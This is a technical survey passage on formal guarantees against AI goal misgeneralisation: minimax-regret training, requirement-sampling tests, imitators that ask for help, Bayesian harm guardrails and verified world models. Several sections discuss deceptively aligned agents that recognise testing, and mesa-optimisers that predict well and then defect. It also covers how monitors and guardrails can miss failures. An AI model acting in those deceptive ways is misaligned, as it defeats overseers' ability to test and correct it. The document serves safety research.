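Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume only that the trained policy scores within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible score, which is more realistic than assuming full optimisation. They then ask which ways of scoring the policy make this assumption enough to rule out the wrong goal.

A level is a fully specified environment, such as one maze, and the agent can see which level it is in. Let $V$ be expected return under the intended objective, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let $\tilde V$ be expected return under a proxy goal. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that maximises $\tilde V$ there also maximises $V$. Training on such a level never penalises an agent for pursuing the proxy perfectly. A level is $C$-distinguishing if at least one policy that maximises $\tilde V$ there falls short of the best possible $V$ by more than $C$.

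In the mazes where the only red object is the door, the best route to something red is also the best route to the door, so these levels are non-distinguishing. A maze with a blue door and a red chair is distinguishing. A maze with a blue door and nothing red is also distinguishing, because every policy there is equally good for an agent that wants red objects, including one that never goes near the door. The agent might still reach the door by chance.

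Let $s$ be the share of distinguishing levels in training and $t$ their share in deployment, and let all other levels be non-distinguishing. The dangerous case is when $s$ is small and $t$ is large.

### Why a high average is not enough

Reinforcement learning usually maximises average return over a fixed distribution of levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if $s \le \varepsilon$, then some policy comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best average training return, pursues the proxy perfectly in every level, and loses more than $tC$ of the intended return in deployment.

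To prove this, we can build the policy one level at a time, which is possible because the agent sees the level. In each non-distinguishing level, let it do anything that maximises the proxy. By definition this also maximises the intended return, so nothing is lost. In each distinguishing level, let it follow one of the proxy-maximising policies that lose more than $C$. No policy can lose more than 1 in any level, so

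$$\text{training loss} \le s \cdot 1 + (1-s)\cdot 0 = s \le \varepsilon, \qquad \text{deployment loss} > t\,C + (1-t)\cdot 0 = t\,C.$$

With $s = 0.01$, $t = 0.9$ and $C = 0.8$, the policy loses at most 0.01 in training and more than 0.72 in deployment. An engineer who stopped training at an average loss of 0.01 could not rule out this policy.

The theorem shows only that such a policy is good enough to pass. It does not show that training will find this policy rather than one that pursues the intended goal and scores the same, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues do not model which of the two a learning algorithm is more likely to find.

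Designers could also keep minimising the usual average loss, but train for longer. A policy that loses at most $\varepsilon$ on average in training loses at most $\varepsilon/s$ on average over the distinguishing levels. If deployment makes those levels more common and changes nothing else, the average deployment loss is at most $t\varepsilon/s$, which is the coverage bound with $\kappa = t/s$. In the example $\kappa$ is 90, so guaranteeing a deployment loss below 0.1 would require a training loss of about 0.001. If $s$ were one in a million, the training loss would have to be about one in ten million.

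### Minimising the worst regret

The alternative is to let an adversary choose the levels. For any policy $\pi$, the adversary picks the distribution of levels $\Lambda$ with the highest expected regret $G(\pi;\Lambda)$, and training looks for the policy that makes this worst case as small as possible:

$$\min_\pi \; \max_\Lambda \; G(\pi;\Lambda).$$

This objective is called minimax expected regret. According to the main theorem of Abdel Sadek and colleagues, a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum loses at most $\varepsilon$ of the intended return under any distribution of levels, including the one in deployment.

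Because the agent sees the level, a single policy can be optimal in every level. That policy has no regret anywhere, so the minimum worst-case regret is zero. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum therefore has a regret of at most $\varepsilon$ against the adversary's worst choice. The adversary could have put all the weight on any single level, so the policy's regret is at most $\varepsilon$ in every level, and so is its average regret over any distribution of levels. The policy that passed with a training loss of 0.01 has a regret above 0.8 on every distinguishing level, so it would now fail by a wide margin.

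The proof doesn't use the proxy, so designers don't need to know $s$, $t$, which levels are distinguishing, or which wrong goal an agent might learn. The condition is also necessary for protection against every shift within the level space. If a policy loses at most $\varepsilon$ under every distribution of levels, it does so under the distributions that contain only one level, so its worst regret is at most $\varepsilon$.

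In some mazes, walls cut the mouse off from the cheese, so every policy scores zero. An adversary that minimises the agent's return can choose these impossible mazes forever, and the agent learns nothing. An adversary that maximises regret gains nothing by picking them, because the agent's regret there is also zero. In experiments with return-minimising adversaries, impossible mazes made up about 80% of the adversary's collection for most training mixtures, compared with about 18% of the ordinary training mazes with cheese in the corner. The resulting agents did badly even in ordinary levels.

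The guarantee is weaker if the agent can't see everything about the level. Suppose a mouse must choose one of two corridors and cannot tell which leads to the cheese. Choosing at random has an expected regret of 0.5 in either level, and no policy has a better worst case. If the cheese is always on the left after deployment, a mouse that always went left would lose nothing, while the mouse that minimised its worst-case regret would lose 0.5 on average. The theorem for this case adds such a gap to $\varepsilon$. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that refining the objective, along the lines of Beukman and colleagues (2024), can address the problem.

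The theorem also bounds the agent's loss rather than its goal, so an agent may still have the wrong inner objective after this training, as long as acting on it results in a loss of at most $\varepsilon$ in every level.

### Whether the assumptions can hold

Designers must be able to train on distinguishing levels, even if they can't recognise them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out that simulators and learned models of environments can already produce a very wide range of situations. But the theorem covers only shifts within the level space. One commenter on Wentworth's post gave an extreme example, in which every training input carries an extra 0 and every deployment input an extra 1. No deployment level is then in the training space, so a policy could have no regret in training and do anything afterwards. The theorem also doesn't cover a deceptively aligned agent that can tell whether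 training is over, unless the designers can create training levels that the agent can't distinguish from deployment.

The reward must also be correct in the distinguishing levels. These tend to be odd cases that the designers didn't think about when they wrote the reward, so errors are more likely there, and a regret-maximising adversary makes them more harmful. Suppose a bug in one maze out of 10,000 rewards the mouse for bumping into a certain wall instead of reaching the cheese. The bug would hardly affect training that maximises average reward across mazes. But a mouse that goes for the cheese has high measured regret in the faulty maze, so the adversary would keep presenting that maze until the mouse learned to bump into the wall. Abdel Sadek and colleagues leave it to future work to treat the intended objective as uncertain in rare levels.

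Finally, the adversary has to find the levels where the agent does badly. If it always finds a distribution whose regret is within $\eta$ of the worst, the bound becomes $\varepsilon + \eta$. This bound holds in theory, but it is difficult to compute before deployment because $\eta$ is hard to measure. A 13 by 13 maze has up to $2^{169}$ arrangements of walls, or about $10^{51}$, so nobody can check them all. If the adversary misses the one kind of level in which the agent fails, it will find only low regret, just as it would if the agent never failed.

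Abdel Sadek and colleagues are optimistic about this last assumption in the long run, because more capable AI systems should also make better adversaries. But the trained agent may also become better at recognising artificial levels, and the theory does not determine which effect would be larger.

### Experiments in small mazes

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the approach in three grid worlds where a mouse moves through a maze. In each, they trained the mouse on mixtures containing from 0.001% to 10% distinguishing levels, with 0% and 100% for comparison. They then tested it almost entirely on distinguishing levels. The last column of the table gives the approximate percentage at which ordinary training on a fixed mixture began to produce the intended behaviour.

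| Environment | Intended goal | Proxy goal | Distinguishing levels | Share needed by ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top left corner | Cheese is elsewhere | 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | Cheese and dish are apart | 1% |
| Keys and chests | Open chests | Collect keys as well as chests | 10 keys and 3 chests, where most training levels have 3 keys and 10 chests | 10% |

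Below these shares, the mouse still did well in ordinary levels but competently pursued the proxy in the distinguishing ones. In the first environment, it ran to the empty corner. This is goal misgeneralisation, not a loss of skill. Langosco and colleagues had earlier found that a share of 2% was enough in a modified version of the game CoinRun.

The two adversarial methods keep a collection of 4,096 levels on which the current policy seems to have the most regret, and train the policy on them. Robust prioritised level replay can only choose among levels that the ordinary training mixture produces. ACCEL also makes random edits to levels it has found, such as moving a wall. In the main experiments, these edits could make slightly changed copies of a distinguishing level but could not turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one.

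Both methods need the best achievable return to calculate regret. In one set of runs, they estimated it as the highest return the mouse had ever obtained in that level. In another, an exact solver computed it.

In the cheese-in-the-corner environment, every adversarial method produced the intended behaviour when 1% of levels were distinguishing, while ordinary training needed 10%. ACCEL with the exact solver was robust in all three environments at every positive share of distinguishing levels tested, down to one in 100,000. The weakest adversarial combination was level replay with estimated regret.

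In the keys and chests environment, ACCEL with estimated regret did worse than ordinary training. A mouse rarely gets a high return by chance when the maze has only three chests, so the highest return seen so far is well below the best possible one. This makes the estimated regret too low in the levels that matter most, and ACCEL's greater freedom to choose levels made the bias more harmful. The best results relied on a solver, which real tasks will seldom have. Even for these small mazes, the keys and chests solver has to check 21,600 orders in which the mouse could collect items.

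The methods in the main experiments failed when training contained no distinguishing levels, because the adversary had none to amplify. A version of ACCEL whose edits could move the cheese freely still succeeded. The adversary needs some way to reach distinguishing levels, but ordinary training does not have to include them.

The trained policies also fell short of the guarantee in less obvious ways. Abdel Sadek and colleagues placed the cheese in each of 122 positions in one maze and found blind spots, where mice trained by certain methods still failed. A policy close to minimising its worst-case regret would have no such blind spots.

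Longer ordinary training was a poor substitute for adversarial training. In the dish environment, with one distinguishing level in 1,000, ordinary training gradually began to produce the right behaviour after 200 million steps. When distinguishing levels were rarer, even 1.5 billion steps of ordinary training did not match what most adversarial methods achieved in 200 million. The adversarial methods took about twice as much computing time per learning step.

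Another test in the dish environment varied how many times the mouse's input showed the dish's position. In the main experiments, the input showed the dish's position six times and the cheese's position once. When it showed each of them once, all methods, including ordinary training, did fairly well even with few distinguishing levels. With more copies of the dish's position, ordinary training became much more likely to produce a mouse that went to the dish. The reward and the levels were the same throughout, so which goal the mouse learned depended partly on which was easier to see, and the theorem about average return doesn't account for this.

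### Sampling requirements instead of searching for the worst case

An adversary protects against rare failures by looking for them. In *Alignment via Generalization*, Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Amnon Shashua instead propose that designers write many separate requirements and test whether a system that meets some of them also meets the rest. They call this Aligned-PAC learning. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", the standard term in learning theory for guarantees that hold with high probability and up to a small error.

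Each requirement consists of a loss function, a distribution of situations and a threshold that the system's average loss over those situations must not exceed. For a self-driving car, one requirement might compare the car's path with a human driver's path on ordinary roads, and another might measure how often the car collides in dangerous situations. If designers used a single average instead, a small improvement on wide, empty roads could outweigh a catastrophic error in a rare emergency. With thresholds, the car gains nothing from driving more like a human once it has met the first requirement. The collision requirement has its own distribution of situations, so the rarity of emergencies on real roads doesn't weaken it.

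The designers also choose a probability distribution over the requirements. They aim for a system with a low probability of violating a requirement drawn from that distribution.

To check a finished system, an evaluator draws $n$ new requirements at random, tries the system on $k$ new situations for each, and accepts it only if its average loss is within the threshold every time. Suppose losses lie between 0 and 1. Call a requirement badly violated if the system's true average loss exceeds the threshold by more than a margin $m$. The evaluator wants a probability of at most $p$ of accepting a system that badly violates more than a share $\varepsilon$ of all requirements. Then it suffices to take

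$$k = \left\lceil \frac{\ln 2}{2m^2} \right\rceil, \qquad n = \left\lceil \frac{2\ln(1/p)}{\varepsilon} \right\rceil.$$

With $m = 0.1$, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $p = 0.05$, this comes to 35 situations for each of 600 requirements, or 21,000 in total.

The proof starts from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far a sample average strays from the true average. It implies that the system passes the test for a badly violated requirement with probability at most $e^{-2km^2}$, and $k$ is chosen to make this at most one half. If more than a share $\varepsilon$ of requirements are badly violated, the system fails the test on each of the $n$ draws with probability at least $\varepsilon/2$, so it passes all of them with probability at most $(1-\varepsilon/2)^n \le e^{-n\varepsilon/2} \le p$. The individual tests can be quite unreliable because the system has to pass so many of them.

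The proof doesn't depend on how the system works or how it was trained, but the system must be fixed before the evaluator draws the requirements. If developers adjust the system after a failed test and retest it on the same requirements, the guarantee no longer holds.

The guarantee also applies to the test rather than to any particular system that passes. If only one candidate in 1,000 were good and 5% of the bad ones passed, about 50 bad systems would pass for every good one. A good system may also fail, because in a small sample it can appear to violate a requirement that it only just meets.

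An evaluator may instead want to know how much worse the system does on new requirements than on those used in training. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua measure performance by squaring the amount by which each loss exceeds its threshold, then averaging the squares. Estimating the difference to within 0.1 with 95% confidence takes 3,506 new requirements and about 70,000 situations if the evaluator tests all requirements equally thoroughly. An error of 0.1 is large on this scale, because a requirement missed by 0.3 contributes only 0.09. Estimating the difference to within 0.01 requires about 350,000 new requirements and 70 million situations.

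Part of the number of situations needed comes from a bias in small samples. A system that exactly meets a requirement will sometimes appear to violate it by chance, and violations can't be negative, so these errors don't average out. A more elaborate estimator tests many requirements briefly and a few in depth, which keeps the bias equally small with fewer situations. The number of situations then grows with the square of the desired accuracy instead of the cube. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua prove that no method can do better in the worst case, apart from constant factors. The number of requirements also has to grow with the square, even if the evaluator learns the system's exact score on each one.

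They also give a training procedure similar in spirit to minimax regret. It repeatedly trains a model on a weighted mixture of the requirements, then increases the weights of those the model violates, so the weights act as the adversary. The final system picks one of the trained models at random each time it is used. If some model could meet every requirement with room to spare, and the learning algorithm finds a nearly optimal model for every set of weights, the final system meets all the training requirements on average, though any single model in it may violate some of them.

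The number of rounds could be a serious obstacle. With 1,000 requirements, 0.1 to spare after allowing for the learning algorithm's errors, and 95% confidence, the theorem's guarantee requires about 32,000 rounds, each of which produces another trained model. Fewer rounds might be enough in practice, but the proof doesn't show that. The procedure also guarantees success only on the requirements used in training. It is not known how many of these a system must meet before it is likely to meet new ones, except in simple cases such as a finite set of possible models with exactly known losses.

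### Requirements outside the distribution

A test based on random requirements does not need an adversary that can find the worst case, but it allows a small share of failures. A system that passes with $\varepsilon = 0.01$ may badly violate one requirement in 100, and that one could be the most important. Designers can give important requirements more weight only if they know which ones those are. The minimax theorem covers every level in the space, so it has no such exception.

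All the guarantees in *Alignment via Generalization* are relative to the chosen distribution of requirements. If no requirement involves snow, a car can pass every test and still be dangerous in snow. Adding requirements helps little if they are near copies of one another. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua suggest that an AI system could propose requirements and search for missing ones, but they note that it might share blind spots with the system under test.

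The proof does not help here because it uses only the probability of drawing each requirement. A requirement with probability zero never appears in a test and adds nothing to the share of violations, however badly the system violates it.

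## Limiting actions with an explicit world model or a request for help

Training cannot cover every situation, so a fourth approach limits what the system can do in those it misses. Before the system acts, a check either compares the proposed action with an explicit world model or hands the decision to a person. If the check is sound, it limits the system's actions regardless of its inner objective.

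### Acting only as far as plausible models agree

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes an imitator, a system that tries to act as a human demonstrator would. The imitator learns while it acts, in an environment that never restarts, so an early mistake may be permanent.

The imitator begins with a finite or countable set of models of the demonstrator. Each model has a prior weight and gives the probability of every action after any history. At each step the imitator does the following:

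1. It updates the weights by Bayes' rule, using only the actions that the demonstrator chose.
2. It ranks the models by weight. It keeps a model if its weight is at least a fraction $\rho$ of the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it.
3. For each action, it finds the lowest probability that any kept model gives, and takes the action with that probability.
4. With whatever probability is left over, it asks the demonstrator to choose.

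Suppose the demonstrator is a doctor choosing between two treatments, and three models remain.

| Model | Weight | Weight as a share of the running total | Probability of treatment 1 | Probability of treatment 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.6 | 1.00 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Second | 0.3 | 0.33 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Third | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0 | 1 |

With $\rho = 0.2$, the imitator keeps the first two models. It chooses treatment 1 itself with probability 0.7 and treatment 0 with probability 0.1, and asks the doctor with probability 0.2. With $\rho = 0.05$ it would also keep the third model, and the probability of asking would rise to 0.9.

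As long as the true model is among those kept, the imitator never chooses an action itself with a higher probability than the demonstrator would, because the lowest value can't exceed the true one. If the true model has prior weight $w$, it stays among those kept forever with probability at least $1 - \rho/w$. To see why, let $w_j$ be the current weight of model $j$, $\pi_j(a)$ the probability it gives to action $a$, and $w_d$ and $\pi_d$ the same quantities for the true model. When the demonstrator acts, the expected value of $1/w_d$ after the update is

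$$\sum_a \pi_d(a)\,\frac{\sum_j w_j\,\pi_j(a)}{w_d\,\pi_d(a)} \;\le\; \frac{1}{w_d},$$

so it never rises on average. A positive quantity with this property has a probability of at most $1/k$ of ever reaching $k$ times its starting value. The true model's weight therefore falls below $\rho$ with probability at most $\rho/w$, and any model with a weight of at least $\rho$ is kept.

### How many requests, and how much protection

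An imitator that always asked for help would be perfectly safe and useless. Let $r_t$ be the probability of asking at step $t$, and $|A|$ the number of actions. Cohen and colleagues prove that

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t r_t^3\Big] \le s, \qquad \text{where } s = \frac{|A|}{\rho^3}\left(\frac{24}{w}+12\right).$$

The total number of requests can still be infinite, but they must become rarer, because otherwise the sum of cubes would be infinite too. With two actions, $w = 0.1$ and $\rho = 0.01$, the constant $s$ is about 504 million, so the bound allows an expected four billion steps on which the imitator is more likely than not to ask.

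In practice, the imitator can ask for help far less often than the theorem allows. In a toy example, an employee of a travel agency describes suitable restaurants for three fussy clients, who leave if the recommendations clearly stop matching their tastes. The imitator starts with about half a million models of the employee. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, of which about 12,000 call for a recommendation, it asked for help 487 times on average, and no client left. With $\rho = 10^{-14}$ and equal prior weights, the theorem would allow a sum of more than $10^{50}$. But the example is favourable because the true model is in the set and the choices for each client never change.

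The other main theorem concerns events that the demonstrator would be unlikely to cause. Let $b$ be the probability of some bad event within $t$ steps if the demonstrator chose every action. Assume that the environment and the demonstrator react to an action in the same way whoever chose it. The probability that the event happens under the imitator while the true model stays among those kept is then at most

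$$\frac{t^2 s}{\big(\log X - 3\log\log(1+X^{1/3})\big)^3}, \qquad \text{where } X = \frac{t^2 s}{27\,b}.$$

This tends to zero as $b$ does, but extremely slowly. With the values above and only 100 steps, it falls below 1 only when $b$ is less than about $10^{-7400}$. We must also add the chance, up to $\rho/w$ (here 10%), that the imitator drops the true model. Lowering $\rho$ by a factor of ten cuts that chance to 1% but multiplies $s$ by a thousand.

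While the true model is kept, the imitator's behaviour can differ from the demonstrator's only because the imitator asks for help. Suppose the second model in the table is the true one. With $\rho = 0.2$, the imitator chooses treatment 1 itself with probability 0.7, and the doctor chooses it in 70% of the cases where the imitator asks, so the patient receives it with probability $0.7 + 0.2\times0.7 = 0.84$. In general, a request probability of $r_t$ can make an action up to $1+r_t$ times as likely as it was under the demonstrator, and these factors multiply over many steps. But an action that the demonstrator would never take still has probability zero, so the guarantee is much more useful for absolute prohibitions than for rare accidents.

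### A harmful optimiser inside one of the models

One of the imitator's models might itself be an optimiser with its own objective. It could predict the demonstrator accurately for a long time, gain weight, and then make a false prediction when the resulting action would serve that objective. An imitator that followed only its highest-ranked model would take that action.

The imitator of Cohen and colleagues gives each action the lowest probability that any of the kept models gives it, so a harmful model can't make an action more likely by giving it a high probability. A harmful model can only lower probabilities, which leads to more requests for help. If the demonstrator then does something to which the harmful model gave a low probability, that model loses weight. *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, a forum post that introduced the paper, presents this as a bound on what mesa-optimisers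 could accomplish, but cautions that eliminating them in practice may not be easy.

A commenter described a case in which the imitator would have to make very many requests for help. There are $N$ models, of which one is true, and $N$ decisions. At one decision, unknown in advance, all the false models predict the same catastrophic action. At each of the others, a single false model disagrees with the rest. The imitator can't tell the dangerous decision from the harmless ones, so it has to ask every time, and the number of requests grows in proportion to $1/w$. One of the paper's authors replied that most false models would make many mistakes early on, so a few requests would eliminate a large share of them. The prior weight of deceptive models relative to the true one remains in dispute.

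The imitator's safety comes from the demonstrator, but this also limits its usefulness, because it can at best do what the demonstrator would have done. The proof also assumes that the computer actually calculates the weights and takes the minimum. If designers trained one large network to approximate the whole procedure, that network could have its own inner objective, and the theorem would no longer apply.

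### Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

Cohen and colleagues' imitator asks for help when its models disagree. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, avoid Bayesian models because they are hard to compute. Their agent instead asks for help when its situation is too far from any in which it has already received help. The payoff at each step is the probability of avoiding an irreparable error at that step, so the product of the payoffs is the probability of avoiding one at every step. Regret is the product that the mentor, the person the agent asks, would achieve on the same inputs, minus the agent's product. Total regret must approach zero, because a catastrophe would still be possible if only the average did.

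Without further restrictions this is impossible. If the share of steps on which an agent asks for help goes to zero, its worst-case regret approaches 1, even if the mentor is perfectly safe. The proof divides the possible inputs, numbers between 0 and 1, into many small sections, each with its own correct action. In sections where the agent has never asked, it can only guess. For example, suppose there are a million steps, 1,000 requests and 30,000 sections. The agent guesses on at least 96% of steps and is wrong about half the time. Each wrong guess can carry an average catastrophe risk of 1 in 120,000, which leaves the agent about a 2% chance of avoiding catastrophe.

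This construction works because the correct actions in different sections have nothing to do with one another. Plaut and colleagues obtain a guarantee by assuming that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class of limited complexity. They measure complexity by VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs on which policies in the class can produce every possible pattern of decisions. They also require that no set of inputs is ever more than $1/\sigma$ times as likely as under some fixed distribution, which is a form of coverage. (A stricter measure of complexity, Littlestone dimension, removes the need for this condition.)

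The other assumption, local generalisation, also appears in the impossibility result. Under this assumption, using the mentor's action from situation $x'$ in situation $x$ changes the risk by at most $L$ times the distance between the two situations. The agent learns which policies fit the mentor's answers and uses one to propose an action. It then finds the nearest situation in which it asked for help and the mentor chose that action. If that situation is more than a threshold $\varepsilon$ away, the agent asks for help again; otherwise it acts. Learning limits how many mistakes the agent makes, and the threshold limits the added risk from each one to $L\varepsilon$. If situations are points in $n$ dimensions and the horizon is $T$ steps, regret shrinks roughly as $T^{-1/(2n+1)}$ and the number of requests grows roughly as $T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)}$.

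Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extend the result to agents that must also earn reward and whose actions affect which situations they meet later. They compare the agent's total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point. An agent that wrecks its car in the first minute is charged for everything the mentor would have earned afterwards, whereas many earlier definitions of regret judged it only on how well it managed with a wrecked car. In this setting, both regret and requests are bounded by a multiple of

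$$T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$$

apart from logarithmic factors. The proof splits regret into two parts. One compares the agent's actions with the mentor's in the situations the agent reaches, and the other compares those situations with the ones the mentor would have reached. If the agent avoids catastrophe in the earlier sense for every admissible risk function, the two sequences of situations stay close, so the second part is small too.

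The share of steps on which the agent asks for help therefore shrinks as $T^{-1/(2n+2)}$. Ignoring constants, an agent in ten dimensions would still ask on about half of the steps in a million-step run, and reducing the share to 1% would take $10^{44}$ steps. Plaut and colleagues attribute this to the number of requests needed to cover a high-dimensional space, and suggest that an initial dataset could help considerably.

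The distance test limits the loss from each action to $L\varepsilon$, whatever the agent's inner objective is. But the guarantee on total loss also requires a learner that makes few mistakes. An agent with a harmful objective could propose the worst permitted action at each of $T$ steps, for a total loss of up to $TL\varepsilon$. With the 2025 paper's threshold of $\varepsilon = T^{-1/(n+1)}$, this total grows without limit as $T$ increases. To keep it bounded, designers would have to set $\varepsilon$ to about $1/T$, and covering the space could then take about $T^n$ requests for help, which is at least one per step.

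### Bounding the probability of harm

A request for help protects only against errors that the helper would avoid. Another possibility is to predict what a proposed action would do and reject it if it's too dangerous. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) studies a check of this kind, called a guardrail. The guardrail assigns weights to theories of the world, each of which gives the probability that an action in a given context will cause harm.

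If one of the theories is right but we don't know which, a majority of them could still be wrong about an action. Using the highest estimate of harm from any theory is always safe, but a single implausible theory could then block every action. So the guardrail also has to consider how plausible each theory is.

If the observations are independent draws from the same distribution and the true theory has positive prior weight, the true theory will have the highest posterior weight after enough data. The theory with the greatest product of posterior weight and predicted probability of harm then gives an upper bound on the true probability of harm, for any action in any context. Its weight is no higher than the true theory's and its product is no lower, so the probability it predicts must be at least the true one. However, the theorem doesn't state how much data is enough.

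An agent's own actions affect what it observes later, so its data will not be independent. For this case, Bengio and colleagues use the same rule for keeping models as the imitator does. If $\rho < p\,w$, where $w$ is again the prior weight of the truth, then with probability at least $1-p$ the true risk of every action at every step is no higher than

$$\max_{\text{kept theories } i} P(\text{harm} \mid \text{theory } i, \text{history}, \text{action}).$$

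With $w = 0.01$ and $p = 0.05$, $\rho$ must be below 0.0005. Suppose one theory has a weight of 0.999 and predicts no harm, while another has a weight of 0.001 and predicts certain harm. The weighted average risk is 0.1%, but the guardrail keeps both theories and gives a bound of 100%.

An experiment shows how much this caution can restrict an agent. At each of up to 25 steps, the agent chose among ten options with uncertain rewards, and a reward above a certain level caused an explosion that ended the episode. The guardrail used 1,024 theories of how the options' known features determine their rewards. With equal prior weights on the theories, the guarantee requires $\rho$ to be below about 0.001, and the guardrail rejected almost every action as $\rho$ approached zero. At middle values of $\rho$, it performed much like a guardrail that used the average prediction. At high values, it usually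 underestimated the risk of actions that had a 50% chance of causing an explosion.

The experiment also included a guardrail that used the true theory. When it allowed any action with a risk of up to 10%, explosions were still frequent, because 25 actions in a row at a 10% risk each have about a 93% chance of causing at least one. The limit on each action's risk must therefore depend on how many actions the agent will perform.

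### Models that designers can inspect

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) sets out a broader programme with three components. A world model describes what the system's outputs would cause. A safety specification states which outcomes are acceptable. A verifier proves that, according to the world model, the system meets the specification, or bounds the probability that it does. The verifier can check the whole system in advance or each output separately, and the system itself need not be interpretable. The paper argues that tests can't provide the same assurance, partly because a deceptively aligned system might recognise when it is being tested.

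They rank world models by how much safety each kind would provide if it worked:

| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None; the assumptions are implicit in the training data and the system's design |
| 1 | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect |
| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, tested on whether it gives enough credence to models that people have made |
| 3 | Causal models, perhaps machine-generated, that human experts have fully audited |
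| 4 | Models formally verified as sound abstractions of physical laws |
| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world |

Engineers have written explicit models by hand for aircraft controllers and self-driving cars, where they know or control the operating conditions. For systems that deal with people or the economy, Dalrymple and colleagues expect that machine learning will have to produce much of the model.

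This kind of explicit model has a different role from the world model that Bellot and colleagues infer from an agent's behaviour. In their medical example, the observer doesn't know which of 64 models the agent uses. A guardrail can treat all 64 as possible theories of what the second drug does. Under these theories, with the drug, treatment 1 could fail for up to 60% of patients and treatment 0 for up to 80%. If the hospital allows a failure rate of at most 50%, the guardrail rejects both treatments and leaves the choice to a doctor, whatever the agent believes or wants.

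The missing data are as much of a problem as before, but the uncertainty is now about the drug, which the hospital can study in a trial, rather than about the beliefs of an agent that might change its behaviour when observed. Experts can also examine the 64 theories and reject any that conflict with what they know about the drug. Auditing an attributed model would not have the same effect, because the agent might not share the experts' view.

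The Scientist AI that Bengio proposes in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) would learn such a model from data. One component generates causal theories to explain the observations, and the other, the inference machine, uses those theories to answer questions. The design is meant to exclude goal-directed behaviour, so that the system has no objective of its own that could affect its answers. It could speed up scientific research, act as a guardrail for other AI systems, or help researchers build more capable AI safely. As a guardrail, it would estimate the probability of harm that Bengio and colleagues bound in theory.

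*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes a more ambitious version of this idea, in which an agent builds a symbolic abstraction alongside a learned predictive model so that a verifier can work on the abstraction as the agent learns. It cites earlier results in which the abstraction's error can be measured, but presents the combined system as a vision. *AI and World Models* (2026) objects that Bengio's short-term plans use neural networks for both components, and that nobody can prove general results about such networks because there is no tractable theory of them. It suggests having AI systems produce proofs of safety that conventional software checks.

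This objection is strongest for estimates of probability. A proof checker can confirm that a proof is valid without any information about the network that produced it, although the proof covers only what follows from the world model. There is no comparable check for a network's estimate that a theory has a weight of 0.001, and the guardrail's bound depends on such estimates.

### How accurate the world model must be

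Berdoz and Wattenhofer (2024), in *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?*, calculate how much accuracy would be enough. They measure alignment by expected future social welfare $\mathcal{W}$, with a discount factor $\gamma$. A policy is probably approximately aligned if, from any given state, it comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best achievable $\mathcal{W}$ with probability at least $1-p$. They prove that a computable policy of this kind exists if the world model $\hat P$ satisfies

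$$\sup_{s,a}\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(\cdot\mid s,a)\,\|\,\hat P(\cdot\mid s,a)\big) < \frac{\varepsilon^2(1-\gamma)^4}{8\,(\Delta \mathcal{W})^2}.$$

$P$ gives the true probabilities of the next state, $\Delta \mathcal{W}$ is the range of possible values of $\mathcal{W}$, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one distribution differs from another. The policy simulates possible futures with $\hat P$, estimates the welfare of each future by asking a sample of citizens, and chooses the action with the best estimate.

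The condition is very strict. If $\varepsilon$ is a tenth of the range and $\gamma = 0.9$, the divergence must be below $1.25\times10^{-7}$, so no event's predicted probability can be off by more than 0.00025. With $\gamma = 0.99$, that limit on the error falls to 0.0000025. Because of the supremum, the condition must hold for every action in every state, including untried ones. A model that met it would therefore already be reliable outside the training distribution. The condition is sufficient but may not be necessary, so a less accurate model might also work, though the theorem does not guarantee it.

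Because this is so hard to achieve, Berdoz and Wattenhofer also define a weaker property. A policy is safe if, with high probability, every action it might take leaves the best achievable welfare above some level $\omega$ on average. They show how to restrict any policy, even one that nobody understands, to actions that pass this test. The restriction stops the agent from ruling out a good future, but doesn't make it bring one about. A government run by such an agent could hoard its tax revenue indefinitely, since it could always spend the money well later.

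### If the true model is missing

The guarantees based on theories or models of the demonstrator hold only if the true theory or model has a positive prior weight. If it's missing, agreement among the rest is weak evidence that they are right. For example, if every theory in a hospital's guardrail assumes that the second drug doesn't interact with treatment 1, the theories will all predict that the treatment is safe, and the guardrail will approve it with high confidence.

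With independent data, the theories that best match the observations eventually dominate, even if none is exactly true. But a theory can match the observations closely and still be wrong about a harm that has never occurred. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that a computational model of a person will always differ from the person, but hope that a close approximation would be enough. Their imitator has an advantage over a guardrail because it only has to model the demonstrator, not the world.

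Plaut and colleagues' algorithm doesn't need an explicit world model, but it does need a measure of distance between situations that reflects danger. Visual similarity can mislead, because a photograph of a maze hardly changes when the cheese moves a few squares, yet the right action may be the opposite. They acknowledge that the algorithm in effect requires a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which nobody has.

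A guardrail with accurate predictions could still approve a harmful action because a sensor failed or because the action didn't go as planned. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a survey of 163 works, traces how errors can enter at six stages, from the initial observations to the updates made after an action, and lead to unsafe decisions.

### If the specification is wrong

A guardrail can be built without knowing the agent's inner objective, but it needs a definition of harm. Writing that definition is again an outer alignment problem, although a list of unacceptable outcomes may be easier to write than a complete objective. Dalrymple and colleagues note that "harm" and "cause" are both hard to formalise, and suggest using several specifications or a distribution over them.

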